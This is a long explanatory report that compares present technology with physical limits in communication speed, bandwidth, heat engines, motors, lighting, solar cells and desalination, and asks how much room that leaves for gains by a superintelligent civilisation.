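# Physical limits and how much an intelligent system could achieve

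## The claim and how distance from a physical limit is measured

A physical limit is a bound that follows from the known laws of nature and holds regardless of a device's design or its builders' budget. For example, no signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, and no engine turns all of its heat into motion. Physicists have worked out such bounds for communication, engines, materials and computation, and in many cases one can measure how far the best machine now in use is from the bound. The size of that gap bears on how much more a civilisation with far more intelligence could achieve than people do today.

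In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Anders Sandberg, a Swedish futurist with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, wrote that people appear to be "far from any fundamental technical limit on computing power" but have "already touched the fundamental limit on communication speed". In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), he said that "it's relatively rare that we're close to these thermodynamic limits", except in a few special cases. He thought that most of what civilisation does could run on much less energy.

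Other writers, including Magnus Vinding and the physicist Tom Murphy, think the same machines have little room left to improve. Vinding doubts that AI will cause explosive economic growth. In *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), published on Do the Math, Murphy estimated that society as a whole could raise its energy efficiency by about a factor of two before reaching theoretical and engineering limits.

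Sandberg's remarks together amount to a claim that most human activities are still far from their physical limits, with the speed of communication as the conspicuous exception. Nobody has done the count that would test this, which would need a list of activities and a rule for weighting them, and the result would vary with the rule. If activities were weighted by energy use, the result would depend largely on engines and power stations that run on heat, which by Murphy's figures account for about two-thirds of American energy use. Weighting by money would make it depend on services. Sandberg grants that it is much less obvious that services need energy at all, so there may be no thermodynamic limit to compare a tax office or a law firm with. The claim therefore has to be tested case by case.

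### Energy, entropy and information

Energy is the capacity to do work, and physicists measure it in joules; lifting a small apple by a metre takes about one. Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. Power matters as well as energy when a task has to be done quickly. Living cells work very close to the thermodynamic ideal, as Sandberg points out in the 2024 interview, but a tree takes years to produce an apple, which is too slow for somebody who wants one now. A machine may therefore use far more than the minimum energy because its owner wants the result sooner.

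Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same from outside. If there are W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is

S = k ln W

where k, Boltzmann's constant, is about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Ink spreads through a glass of water because its particles have vastly more ways of being scattered than of sitting together in one corner. The second law of thermodynamics is the general rule: the entropy of a closed system never falls. An engineer can lower it in one place only by raising it at least as much somewhere else, usually by giving off heat, and many minimum energy costs have their origin here. Mining and recycling are both sorting operations in this sense. Even a perfect desalination plant has to spend a certain amount of energy to separate the salt from the water.

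A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Someone who does not know the value of a bit faces two possible arrangements, so W is 2 and the entropy is k ln 2. This link between computing and thermodynamics is why erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit.

The speed of a connection can mean its latency, which is the time a signal takes to arrive, or its bandwidth, which is the amount of information it carries per second. A lorry carrying a thousand 20-terabyte disks on a ten-hour drive has a bandwidth of more than four trillion bits per second, but a latency of ten hours. The speed of light limits latency to at least roughly one nanosecond per foot of distance. Bandwidth has a separate limit that depends on the power of the transmitter, among other things, and Sandberg says that people are clearly far from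 it. His statement that communication has reached its limit is about latency only.

### Four things that people call limits

Much of the disagreement in this area comes from using the word "limit" in several senses. Sandberg separates physical, logical and technical limits on computing. For activities in general, it helps to distinguish four kinds of limit.

A *physical limit* comes from a law of nature, while a *design limit* applies to one kind of device and another kind may pass it. For example, a silicon transistor cannot be smaller than an atom, and quantum effects that let electrons leak through thin barriers will stop the shrinking before that, but neither fact determines how well a computer built on some other principle might perform. The distinction is not always clear. Sandberg notes that molecules begin to break up if they are made to switch more than about 10¹⁵ times a second.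 This is a physical limit for anything held together by chemical bonds, but it would not apply to a computer made of nuclear matter, if such a thing is possible.

A *mathematical limit* concerns the number of steps a problem requires on any hardware. In the textbook example, sorting a list, N items can stand in N! different orders (N! is the product of all whole numbers up to N). Comparing two items yields at most one bit of information about which order is right, so any method that sorts by comparisons needs at least log₂ N! comparisons in the worst case. For a million items, that is more than 18 million. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a ceiling on software partly because the running time of a fair share of standard algorithms already grows at the theoretical minimum rate. Sandberg thinks the distance from a mathematical limit is harder to estimate than the distance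 from a physical one, because real problems are rarely specified well enough. A programmer who knows something extra about the data can often change the problem so that the bound no longer applies.

The remaining limits are *practical limits* of cost, time or permission, and these usually stop people first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI systems that help to build their successors, argues that power, cooling and data-centre buildings grow at the pace of construction and may hold progress back well before fundamental limits on computation become relevant. Some practical limits have little to do with physics. In Hear This Idea's *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023), Sandberg describes a friend whose company relied on diamond blades for cutting tissue. The supplier became unable to deliver them because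 the man who made them had retired and none of his colleagues could make them particularly well. Sandberg also blames regulation for part of the cost of nuclear power. Governments had reason to control a technology that could also be used for weapons, and he says their rules locked in large, expensive reactors while solar panels kept getting cheaper.

Confusing physical limits with practical ones can make a reader too pessimistic or too optimistic. A reader who mistakes the end of transistor shrinking for a physical limit on computing will conclude that computers have little room left to improve, and one who forgets the practical limits will expect every improvement that physics allows to arrive soon.

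### Putting a number on the distance

The room for improvement in an activity is the ratio of the physical limit to present performance, or the inverse where less is better, as with energy per task. Because these ratios range from barely above one to numbers with dozens of digits, people usually state them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand. Efficiency has an especially low ceiling in devices that convert energy from one form to another, such as engines and motors, because they can never deliver more energy than they take in. Murphy notes that a device that is 50 per cent efficient can at best double its output. At 90 per cent, the remaining factor is 1.11, or about a twentieth of an order of magnitude. Heat pumps, including refrigerators, are an exception because they can move more heat than the energy they consume. Their ceiling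 depends on the two temperatures they work between, and Murphy puts it at 1,100 per cent for a refrigerator in a room.

The distance from a limit depends on what one measures. Going from 90 to 99 per cent efficiency adds only a tenth to a motor's output but cuts its waste heat by a factor of ten, which could matter a great deal to an engineer trying to keep it cool. A machine also has several limits at once. In an earlier paper on very large computers, Sandberg treats the density of the parts, their speed, the communication delay between them and the energy supply as separate constraints. These constraints conflict, since a bigger computer has room for more parts but its signals take longer to cross it.

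The distance also depends on which limit is chosen. Sandberg puts today's computers about five orders of magnitude below the switching speed at which molecules break up. He also cites a bound of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a one-kilogram computer in any state of matter. A machine running at that speed would resemble a small piece of the Big Bang. Both comparisons are correct, but the distance to the molecular bound is a much better guide to what anyone might build.

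A bound of this kind shows only what is impossible, so Sandberg uses what he calls exploratory engineering to show what could be achieved. This means taking well-understood physics, ignoring the budget, adding a safety factor wherever knowledge is uncertain, and working out a design in enough detail to be confident that it would function. In the late 1930s the British Interplanetary Society did this for a rocket that would carry people to the Moon and back. Nobody built it, and it differed a good deal from the rocket that eventually flew, but by the physics of the day it ought to have worked. The best achievable performance lies somewhere between such a design and the physical bound. If no known design comes near the bound, the calculated room for improvement is a maximum, and the true room may be much smaller.

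### What a ceiling means for an argument about intelligence

Superintelligence here means an AI system more capable than large organisations of human experts across nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition follows *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report. Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), is less demanding. It describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains. The stricter definition suits a discussion of limits better because organisations, not individuals, build chip factories and power grids.

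A physical limit caps what any intelligent system could achieve. For example, no system on Earth could get a reply from Mars in under about six minutes, even when the planet is at its closest. Some claims about superintelligence fail simply because they would violate such a limit. A distant limit rules out very little, so claims within it have to be judged on other grounds.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the mathematics of a distant ceiling in a footnote. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from exponential growth, in which a capability A grows at a rate proportional to its own size, and subtracts a term that is tiny at first:

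dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here k is the growth rate without a ceiling and K is the ceiling. When A is a thousandth of K, the second term slows growth by a tenth of one per cent, too little to notice, and when A is half of K, it slows growth by half. If growth follows this curve, a limit several orders of magnitude away barely affects present trends, so steady progress is not evidence that the limit is absent.

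The distance to a physical limit also doesn't determine when it will be reached. Estimating a date requires a growth rate and the assumption that it will last. If computers double in performance every 18 months, each tenfold improvement takes about five years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another Google DeepMind paper, cites a calculation that at this rate Moore's law, the long-running doubling of computer performance, must end by 2250, and concludes that limits so remote have no meaningful effect on forecasts of advanced AI. Murphy did a similar calculation for energy efficiency, with a factor of two left to gain and an improvement of one per cent a year, and found that the gains would run out this century. Both dates assume a constant growth rate until the limit is reached. If growth slows near the limit, as it does in *GATE*, reaching it takes longer.

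The dispute about superintelligence is therefore only partly about physics. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that human brains are nowhere near the limits of physical possibility and that machines could get near them. Vinding could accept this and still expect slow growth, because he thinks that progress depends on many kinds of tool, several of which have little room left to improve. Genewein and colleagues take accelerating progress seriously but warn that superintelligence would not be omnipotent. These writers disagree about whether large room for improvement in some activities can make up for very little in others, and about how fast intelligence alone can close the gap to physical limits. Sandberg does not claim to know the answers. He told Hear This Idea that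 how much intelligence people can cheaply obtain and how hard new technology is to find are independent quantities, so humanity might be close to the end of technology or only at the start of it.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours about *Grand Futures*, his long-planned book on what the laws of physics would allow a civilisation to do, he asked whether we are "close to the edges" or have directions in which much more is possible. This report tests that question on nine cases: communication, engines and other machines, manufacturing, the energy used in computing, the speed and size of computers, the human brain, problems that are hard for any computer, the prediction of chaotic systems such as the weather, and the supply of energy. They range from signal speed, which is at its limit, through electric motors, which are close to theirs, to the energy used in computing, which is far from its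 limit. For each case, the report needs to establish the limit, present performance, the distance between the two, and what stops people first. Because the cases were chosen to cover this range, the share of them that are far from a limit can't be used to estimate the share of all human activities that are.

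## Communication: signals already travel near the speed of light

Light travels through a vacuum at 299,792 kilometres per second, a speed physicists write as c. Under Einstein's special theory of relativity no signal can travel faster. Part of the reason is energy. An object of mass m moving at speed v has the energy

E = mc² / √(1 − v²/c²)

The energy of an object with mass grows without bound as its speed approaches c, the speed of light, so no finite amount of fuel can bring it to that speed. A stronger argument, based on cause and effect, also applies to signals that always travel faster than light and never have to accelerate. Observers moving relative to each other disagree about the timing of distant events. If a signal travelled at a speed u greater than c, anyone moving in the same direction faster than c²/u (which is less than c) would find that it arrived before it was sent. Two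 people moving apart with such transmitters could arrange for an answer to arrive before the question was sent. Quantum entanglement links measurements on distant particles, but it can't send messages faster than light, because neither party can choose the results and so neither can encode a message in them.

Most signals people use already travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Sandberg gives 50 to 99 per cent for electric cables, about 70 per cent for optical fibre and nearly 100 per cent for radio. Light is slower in glass because its electric field sets the electrons in the glass moving, and the waves they give off combine with the original into one that advances more slowly. The glass in optical fibre slows light by a factor of about 1.47, to roughly 204,000 kilometres per second.

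### New York to London and back

The shortest surface route from New York to London is about 5,570 km. A signal moving at c needs a little over 37 milliseconds (ms) to go there and back, and light in a straight glass fibre needs about 55 ms. In 2015, Hibernia Networks announced in *Hibernia Express Transatlantic Cable Route* that its cable had a tested round trip of under 58.95 ms between data centres in Slough, just west of London, and Secaucus, New Jersey. *EXA subsea routes across the Atlantic*, a list published by the cable's present owner, EXA Infrastructure, still describes it as the fastest route between New York and London.

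The remaining factor is therefore about 1.6, or a fifth of an order of magnitude. The glass accounts for about 17.5 of the 22 ms above the minimum, and the equipment and bends in the route account for the rest. The undersea part takes 44.92 ms according to Converge Digest's *Hibernia trims latency on transatlantic*, almost exactly the time light in glass needs to cover 4,600 km twice. Straightening the route further would be expensive. According to Equinix's *Hibernia Subsea Cable Clears a Tougher Path to Offer Lower Latency* (2015), the builders had already crossed shallow water that cable companies usually avoid because of ships' anchors, and had buried armoured cable one to three metres deep for more than 1,200 miles. Ordinary internet traffic is slower than traffic on this cable because it also waits in congested networks and overloaded routers.

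A round trip along the Earth's surface between two points on opposite sides takes at least about 133 ms. Only a signal that went through the planet could be faster, and even a straight path would take 85 ms. Neutrinos could take that path because they pass through rock almost unhindered, but they are hard to detect for the same reason.

### The last factor of 1.6

Financial traders have paid the most to reduce communication delays, because whoever reacts first to a price change in one city can profit from it in another. A fibre link built for them between Chicago and the New York area cost about $300 million, according to media estimates cited in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013). Microwave links were soon faster. *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (2015) puts the microwave round trip at 8.5 ms, only 0.6 ms above the light-speed minimum.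 One such link relays the signal through 18 towers.

Towers cannot cross an ocean, but shortwave radio can, because it bounces off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. STAC (2023), which tests trading technology, measured an average one-way time of 24.8 ms from Chicago to London, a trip that takes light about 21 ms. But the link could carry only six bits every five milliseconds, and at that rate a one-megabyte photograph would take nearly two hours. For New York to London, Jason England of TD Securities claims that radio can manage 22 ms one way.

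Satellites that pass data to each other by laser also send it across an ocean at the full speed of light, though over a longer path. With satellites at a height of 550 km, the signal has to travel up and back down, and the arc in between is about 9 per cent longer than the route along the ground. The best-case round trip between New York and London is about 48 ms. By the same arithmetic, satellites are faster than straight glass fibre only beyond about 2,900 km. Real paths are longer because satellites are seldom directly overhead or lined up along the route.

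Hollow-core fibre carries light through an air-filled channel, surrounded by thin glass membranes that keep the light from escaping. Saber and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Silica Assumptions*, give a delay of 3.3 microseconds per kilometre, compared with 4.9 in ordinary fibre. Older versions lost too much of the signal to be useful over long distances. This loss is measured in decibels (dB), and a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the power. Loss in the best glass fibre fell only from 0.154 dB per kilometre in 1985 to 0.1396 in 2024. In 2025 Petrovich, Numkam Fokoua and colleagues, in *Broadband optical fibre with an attenuation lower than 0.1 decibel per kilometre*, reported 0.091 dB per kilometre over a 15 km hollow-core fibre. At that rate, 12 per cent of the light is left after 100 km, compared with 4 per cent in the best glass fibre.

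Researchers have since reported lower losses. *Energy-Efficient Hollow-Core Fibre Transmission* (2026) cites a 2025 result of 0.052 dB/km over 40 km, and Franco's *A hollow-core fiber cable just carried 51.3 Tb/s across 200 km* reports that the Chinese manufacturer YOFC has reached 0.040 dB/km in the laboratory. Such records call for some caution because losses this small are hard to measure on short fibres. When Petrovich and colleagues tested an earlier fibre of about 4 km, their results ranged from 0.055 to 0.11 dB/km depending on the method.

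Replacing the glass core of an optical cable with air makes signals faster, but leaves almost no further speed to gain. Lower loss reduces the number of amplifiers needed without making the light faster. Mediasat's *China Sets Distance Record for Hollow-Core Fiber Transmission* (2026) describes a 1,007 km link that a signal crossed in 3.43 ms, about 2 per cent longer than light would take in a vacuum. A hollow-core cable of that quality along the whole present New York–London route would cut the round trip to about 41 ms.

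| New York–London round trip | Time | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Light in vacuum, shortest surface path | 37 ms | 1.0 |
| Hollow-core fibre on the present cable route (calculated) | 41 ms | 1.1 |
| Shortwave radio (industry claim) | 44 ms | 1.2 |
| Laser links between satellites at 550 km (calculated, best case) | 48 ms | 1.3 |
| Perfectly straight glass fibre (calculated) | 55 ms | 1.5 |
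| Best cable (measured) | 59 ms | 1.6 |

Building the hollow-core cable in the table would take no scientific breakthrough, but it would be costly and awkward. RCR Wireless News' *Hollow core fiber's big test* (2026) quotes an equipment maker saying that the fibre costs significantly more to make and install than glass, tolerates bending badly, and sucks in light-absorbing gases such as carbon dioxide if an end is left unsealed. Deployment has begun on land. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft-backed research team builds hollow-core cable with lowest signal loss recorded* reports that Microsoft had about 1,200 km carrying live traffic, and TechRadar's *Forget broadband buffering* forecasts around 15,000 km in Microsoft's network by the end of 2026. The evidence at ocean length comes from the laboratory, where Hong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time, Fully-Loaded C-band, Low-Latency, Long-Haul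 Transmission over Hollow-Core Fiber*, sent data up to 11,154 km by circulating it through a loop of about 360 km.

### Bandwidth is much further from its ceiling

Petrovich and colleagues estimate that when telephone companies replaced copper coaxial cables with optical fibre, the amount of information a line could carry rose more than a millionfold. Latency hardly changed, because signals in copper already moved at a large fraction of the speed of light.

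The American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the limit on a channel's capacity in 1948. For a channel with random background noise it is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies the channel uses, in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. No code, however clever, can carry data without errors at a higher rate.

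NICT's *World Record* (2026), from Japan's national communications laboratory, reports the record for a standard fibre: 450 terabits (trillion bits) per second over 39 km of fibre already installed in London. The experiment used 42.4 trillion hertz of the spectrum, while commercial systems use up to about 10 trillion. Each hertz carried about 5.3 bits per second in each of light's two polarisations, which can carry separate data. By Shannon's formula, that rate requires a signal at least 39 times as strong as the noise. Doubling the signal's power would then add less than a fifth to the capacity, whereas doubling the range of frequencies at the same signal-to-noise ratio would double it. In glass, extra power eventually reduces capacity, because intense light changes the glass and the channels start to interfere with each other.

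Yang, Aparecido and colleagues (2026), in *423.7 + 426.5 Tb/s GMI Bi-Directional HCF Transmission*, say that transmission experiments already use nearly all the frequencies that standard fibre carries with low loss. This is another design limit, and they got past it by using hollow-core fibre. Because an air core scatters very little light backwards, they could use the same frequencies in both directions at once and carry a total of about 850 terabits per second over 60 km.

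Shannon's formula applies to each channel separately, so engineers can also raise a fibre's capacity by adding channels. The highest rate reported for any single fibre appears to be 22.9 petabits (thousand trillion bits) per second, in NICT's *World Record Optical Fiber Transmission Capacity Doubles to 22.9 Petabits per Second* (2023). NICT put this at more than 1,000 times the rate of deployed systems. The fibre was 13 km long and had 38 cores, each carrying three distinct patterns of light. Records over longer distances are lower. NICT's *World Record Achieved in Transmission Capacity and Distance* (2025) reports 1.02 petabits per second over 1,808 km, through a 19-core fibre of standard thickness.

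The physical ceiling is higher still. A beam of light or radio waves cannot carry more information than its entropy allows, and Sandberg cites a bound that Lachmann and others derived from this in 2004. For a transmitter and a receiver that each have an area of A square metres, d metres apart, using P watts, the maximum in bits per second is

1.1194 × 10²¹ × √(A/d) × P^(3/4)

Two one-square-metre panels a kilometre apart, with one watt of power, could in principle exchange about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ bits per second. That is about 1,500 times the 22.9-petabit record and nearly 80,000 times the record for standard fibre. The comparison is loose, since a panel is far larger than a fibre and a fibre keeps its light from spreading. The limit also rises with area and power, so no single figure describes the room for improvement. Sandberg notes that if users' bandwidth kept growing by 50 per cent a year,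 it would reach the physical limits before the end of this century.

### The telegraph, and the people at either end

In the 1850s a letter between London and New York took about ten days each way by steamship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable opened in 1858 and failed within weeks, but lasting cables followed in the next decade. The round trip now takes 59 ms, which is about 30 million times faster than by steamship, or seven and a half orders of magnitude. The speed of light allows only a further fifth of an order of magnitude. Vinding counts this improvement among the large steps that civilisation cannot repeat. The economist Robert Gordon argued similarly about other technologies in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), holding that many of the great inventions could happen only once.

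For short messages Vinding is right. The full time to deliver a message, though, is

T = d/v + L/C

where d is the distance, v the speed of the signal, L the length of the message in bits and C the capacity of the channel. The telegraph did away with nearly all of the first term and left a large second one: Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to the American president in 1858 took about 16 hours to transmit. The second term has been falling ever since. The contents of a 20-terabyte disk need 44 hours on a connection of one gigabit per second, and would need about a third of a second at the rate NICT achieved in London. Anyone who moves large amounts of data can still expect gains of many orders of magnitude.

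Short signals between distant places with a good direct link therefore already travel close to the speed limit, but people take much longer to read and consider what they receive. An email can cross the Atlantic in 30 ms, but most adults read about 250 words a minute, so a 500-word email takes two minutes to read, and the recipient may think about it for a day. A perfect cable would save 11 ms. When computers make the decisions, the whole exchange can come close to the limit. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) describes price changes in Chicago that triggered trades in New Jersey almost as soon as light could have travelled between them.

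No known law of physics requires reading or deciding to be as slow as they are in people. In one of Sandberg's examples, a car's airbag controller takes no more than 15 to 30 ms from the start of a crash to decide whether to fire, about as long as a signal now takes to get from New York to London.

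## Engines, motors, lamps and rockets: efficient machines in inefficient tasks

Sandberg treats signal speed as an exception to a general rule. Machines that convert energy look like a second exception, because many already achieve more than half the efficiency that physics allows and so can never become twice as efficient. This exception looks more important, since almost everything people make, move, heat or light depends on these machines.

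### Heat engines and the Carnot limit

A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into motion and gives off the rest to something colder. Petrol engines, jet engines and most power stations work this way. The second law of thermodynamics limits how much of the heat they can use. A body at temperature T that gives up an amount of heat Q loses entropy equal to Q/T, and a body that takes in heat gains entropy by the same rule. (T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, which counts from absolute zero, so a room is at about 300 K.) If an engine draws heat Qh from a source at temperature Th and releases heat Qc to surroundings at temperature Tc, the total entropy cannot fall, so

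Qc/Tc ≥ Qh/Th

The engine turns the difference between Qh and Qc into work. Its efficiency is therefore

(Qh − Qc)/Qh ≤ 1 − Tc/Th

This is the Carnot limit, named after the French engineer Sadi Carnot, who argued in 1824 that it depends only on the two temperatures. In his Do the Math essay, Murphy takes a heat source at 1,500 K, which is hot for a power plant, and surroundings at room temperature. Tc/Th is then 0.2, so even a perfectly built engine can turn at most 80 per cent of the heat into work and must release the rest as waste heat.

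In 2011 Murphy put the efficiency of ordinary fossil-fuel and nuclear plants at 30 to 40 per cent. Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* now gives the record as 64.18 per cent, which Siemens Energy achieved in May 2024 at Keadby 2 in England. Plants of this type burn gas in one turbine and use its hot exhaust to make steam for another. Murphy's ceiling of 80 per cent would allow a further improvement by a factor of 1.25. The hottest gas turbines run at nearly 1,900 K, which raises the ceiling to 84 per cent and the factor to 1.3.

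Part of that gap exists because engines have to run at a useful speed. Heat flows quickly only across a large temperature difference, and every such flow creates entropy, so an engine reaches the Carnot limit only if it runs infinitely slowly. In a simple textbook model, an engine delivers the most power at an efficiency of 1 − √(Tc/Th), which is 55 per cent for Murphy's temperatures. In the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Engineering Fundamentals of Energy Efficiency*, Cullen (2009) expected that fuel-burning power stations would not get much above 65 per cent.

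The Carnot limit applies to engines that run on heat, but a fuel cell turns the chemical energy in fuel directly into electricity. *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency* reports that a fuel-cell plant from the German company Reverion has beaten the Keadby record. An engineer who wants electricity from gas can therefore avoid the Carnot limit by choosing a different design.

### Motors, lamps, solar cells and desalination

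An electric motor's theoretical maximum efficiency is 100 per cent, because it does not run on heat. *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency* (Paoli and Cullen, 2019) estimated how close engineers could get to such maximums if they ignored cost but still had to accept friction and the properties of real materials. The best industrial motors on sale reach 96.8 per cent, and the estimated limit is about 98. Reaching that limit would require rotors without copper losses and cores of amorphous metal, and would increase output by about one per cent.

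Lamps have a less definite limit, because it depends on what counts as white light. Engineers measure light in lumens, which weight each colour by the eye's sensitivity to it. Murphy calculated that a lamp that emitted exactly the visible part of the daylight spectrum could give at most 251 lumens per watt. Paoli and Cullen allowed spectra that favour the colours the eye sees best, and calculated a practical limit of 284 to 350. When Murphy wrote in 2011, LEDs gave 60 to 80 lumens per watt. Household bulbs that give about 210 have since gone on sale, so most of the improvement possible under his limit has already happened.

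A solar cell made from a single material loses energy in two main ways. Light with too little energy frees no electrons, and light with more than enough loses the surplus as heat. In Resilience's *Don't be a PV efficiency snob*, Murphy calculates that silicon loses 23 per cent of the sunlight in the first way and 33 per cent in the second, leaving 44 per cent. Every cell must also emit some light. The physicists William Shockley and Hans Queisser combined these losses in 1961, and their limit for the best possible single material is 33.7 per cent. NLR, the American energy laboratory formerly called NREL, lists a gallium arsenide cell at 29.1 per cent. Silicon has reached 28.13 per cent, according to China Daily's *Longi sets world records for silicon solar cell and module efficiency* (2026).

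The Shockley–Queisser limit is also a design limit. A tandem cell stacks two materials, each of which absorbs the light that suits it. pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026) describes one that has passed the limit, and gives 43 per cent as the ceiling for its type. An ideal heat engine with the Sun's surface, at about 5,800 K, as its hot source would have a Carnot limit of 95 per cent. Even by that measure, the best tandem cell could improve by less than a factor of three.

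The minimum energy needed to desalinate seawater is easy to estimate. Fresh water tends to flow through a membrane into salt water, and stopping it takes a pressure of about 27 atmospheres. Pushing one cubic metre of fresh water the other way against that pressure takes about 2.7 million joules, or 0.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh). As fresh water leaves, the remaining brine becomes saltier and the required pressure rises, so a plant that extracts half of the water needs at least about 1.04 kWh per cubic metre. Large modern plants use roughly 3 kWh per cubic metre, part of it to pump and clean the seawater before it reaches the membrane.

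| Machine | Good present performance | Limit | Factor left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial electric motor | 96.8% | 100% | 1.03 |
| Single-material solar cell | 29.1% | 33.7% | 1.2 |
| Gas power station | 64% | 80–84% | 1.3 |
| LED bulb | 210 lumens per watt | 284–350 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Desalination plant | 3 kWh per cubic metre | 1.04 | 3 |

Not one of these machines has an order of magnitude left.

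### Murphy's factor of two

Murphy, who calculates elsewhere that growing energy use would eventually overheat the Earth, asked whether better efficiency could keep the economy growing once energy use had stopped rising. Heat engines account for by far the largest share of energy use, and he thought that even doubling their efficiency was probably impractical. Motors, pumps, battery chargers, hydroelectric plants and power lines were already around 90 per cent efficient. Refrigerators could still become three times as efficient.

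A large efficiency gain in a small sector saves little energy overall. Furnaces and water heaters took about 10 per cent of society's energy budget, so replacing them all with perfect heat pumps, a tenfold improvement, would save 9 per cent of the total. Murphy put the efficiency of an electric car's battery and motor at 70 per cent and that of a petrol engine at 20 per cent. But if the electricity comes from a 40 per cent efficient power station along lines that lose a tenth of it, the electric car turns only 25 per cent of the fuel's energy into motion. From such calculations, he estimated that society as a whole could become twice as efficient. He allowed that others might prefer a factor of three or four, but said that this would change when the gains run out, not the result.

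Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* cites efficiencies of around 90 per cent for pumps and motors and above 40 per cent for the best solar panels, and infers that many technologies "cannot be made orders of magnitude more efficient". If so, getting much more from them requires building more of them. Vinding gives this as one of several reasons to doubt explosive growth. His solar figure fits only laboratory cells under concentrated sunlight. The best module for ordinary sunlight reaches 34.4 per cent, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). His point still holds, because raising that to 100 per cent would be only about a threefold improvement, far short of an order of magnitude.

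The argument is hard to fault when applied to individual devices, and a more intelligent designer would face the same limits. Its weakness is that it leaves out what the devices are for. People want water upstairs, a warm room or a journey to work, and an almost perfectly efficient machine may be part of a very wasteful way of providing these.

### From fuel to service

An electric heater turns all of its electricity into heat, so it is 100% efficient by the usual measure. But a heat pump can deliver up to Th/(Th − Tc) units of heat for each unit of electricity, where Th and Tc are the indoor and outdoor temperatures in kelvin. For a room at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside, this is 293/20, or nearly 15. The heater therefore uses almost 15 times the minimum electricity needed to warm the room.

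To compare such machines fairly, engineers use exergy, the most work that a given supply of energy could provide. Electricity is nearly all exergy, while lukewarm water contains very little. Cullen and Allwood (2010), in *Theoretical efficiency limits in energy conversion devices*, applied this measure to global energy use. They followed energy from the fuel through refineries and power stations to the device that makes heat, motion, light or cold, and multiplied the efficiencies along the way. For electric motors, Cullen's thesis gives efficiencies of 93 per cent for preparing the fuel, 32 per cent for generating and distributing the electricity, and 56 per cent for the motor together with the pump or compressor it drives, which makes 17 per cent for the whole chain. The overall figure was 2 per cent for cooling, 4 per cent for lighting and 25 per cent for aircraft engines, which was the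 highest.

The world average was 11 per cent, so by this measure perfect devices could do the same work with almost 90 per cent less energy. Most of the waste had little to do with badly made machines. Friction caused only about a twentieth of the losses, while more than 40 per cent came from letting heat flow from something very hot to something much cooler, as when a gas flame warms a room. The average gas burner turned 64 per cent of the fuel's energy into useful heat but used only 13 per cent of its exergy.

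Cullen later criticised this figure himself. In a 2019 study, Paoli and Cullen objected that theoretical limits can't be reached in practice, and calculated that devices at their technical limits would save only 25 per cent of the energy used by consumers in the United Kingdom. The saving was 46 per cent in transport, 14 per cent in buildings and 8 per cent in industry. Better machines already on sale would provide about three-fifths of the total saving. The two results differ so much partly because Paoli and Cullen leave out power stations and count energy instead of exergy. By their measure, a gas boiler that is 93 per cent efficient has almost no room for improvement, even though a good heat pump could warm the same house with far less energy. They defend this choice by arguing that a household wants warmth and has no use for the work the gas could have done. That is reasonable for comparing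 boilers, but it hides the gain from replacing the boiler with something else.

Energy is also lost after a device has converted it. A car loses the motion its engine produces to the air, the tyres and the brakes, and a house loses the heat from its boiler through the walls. Cullen and his colleagues call the car and the house passive systems. Their energy use has no theoretical minimum above zero, because a perfectly insulated house would need no heating, and a vehicle travelling between two places at the same height could in principle recover at the end whatever energy it spent on picking up speed. The ratio of present use to the minimum would therefore be infinite, which is no use to an engineer.

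Cullen, Allwood and Borgstein (2011), in *Reducing energy demand*, therefore asked what was practically achievable. They described each kind of building, factory system and vehicle with simple engineering equations, changed the design as far as they thought credible, and recalculated its energy use. The changes would save 73 per cent of the world's energy without improving any engines. Some of the largest savings came from better insulation and lighter vehicles.

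The credibility of the changes is a matter of judgement. New Scientist's *Efficiency could cut world energy use over 70 per cent* (2011) quotes Allwood admitting that the study's 300-kilogram cars would be at risk if they hit heavier ones. Nick Eyre of Oxford thought some assumptions were too cautious, because architects can already do better than the study's building standard of 15 kWh of heating per square metre. These remarks concern safety and building practice, and neither man suggests that physics rules out the changes.

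Saving 73 per cent of the energy means providing the same services with 27 per cent of it, a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency. Multiplying this by Murphy's factor of two for the devices gives a rough estimate of about seven, which is more than three times Murphy's figure but less than one order of magnitude.

Murphy anticipated part of this reply. He agreed that people could insulate homes, travel more slowly and use less water in showers, but argued that such savings cannot go on forever, because a hot shower needs a certain amount of energy. He is right that there is a minimum, but it is far below the amount of heat the water absorbs. Heating 50 litres of water from 10 °C to 40 °C takes 6.3 million joules (MJ) of heat. A perfect electric heater would use 6.3 MJ of electricity to supply it, while an ideal heat pump drawing on surroundings at 10 °C would use only about 0.3 MJ, roughly 20 times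 less.

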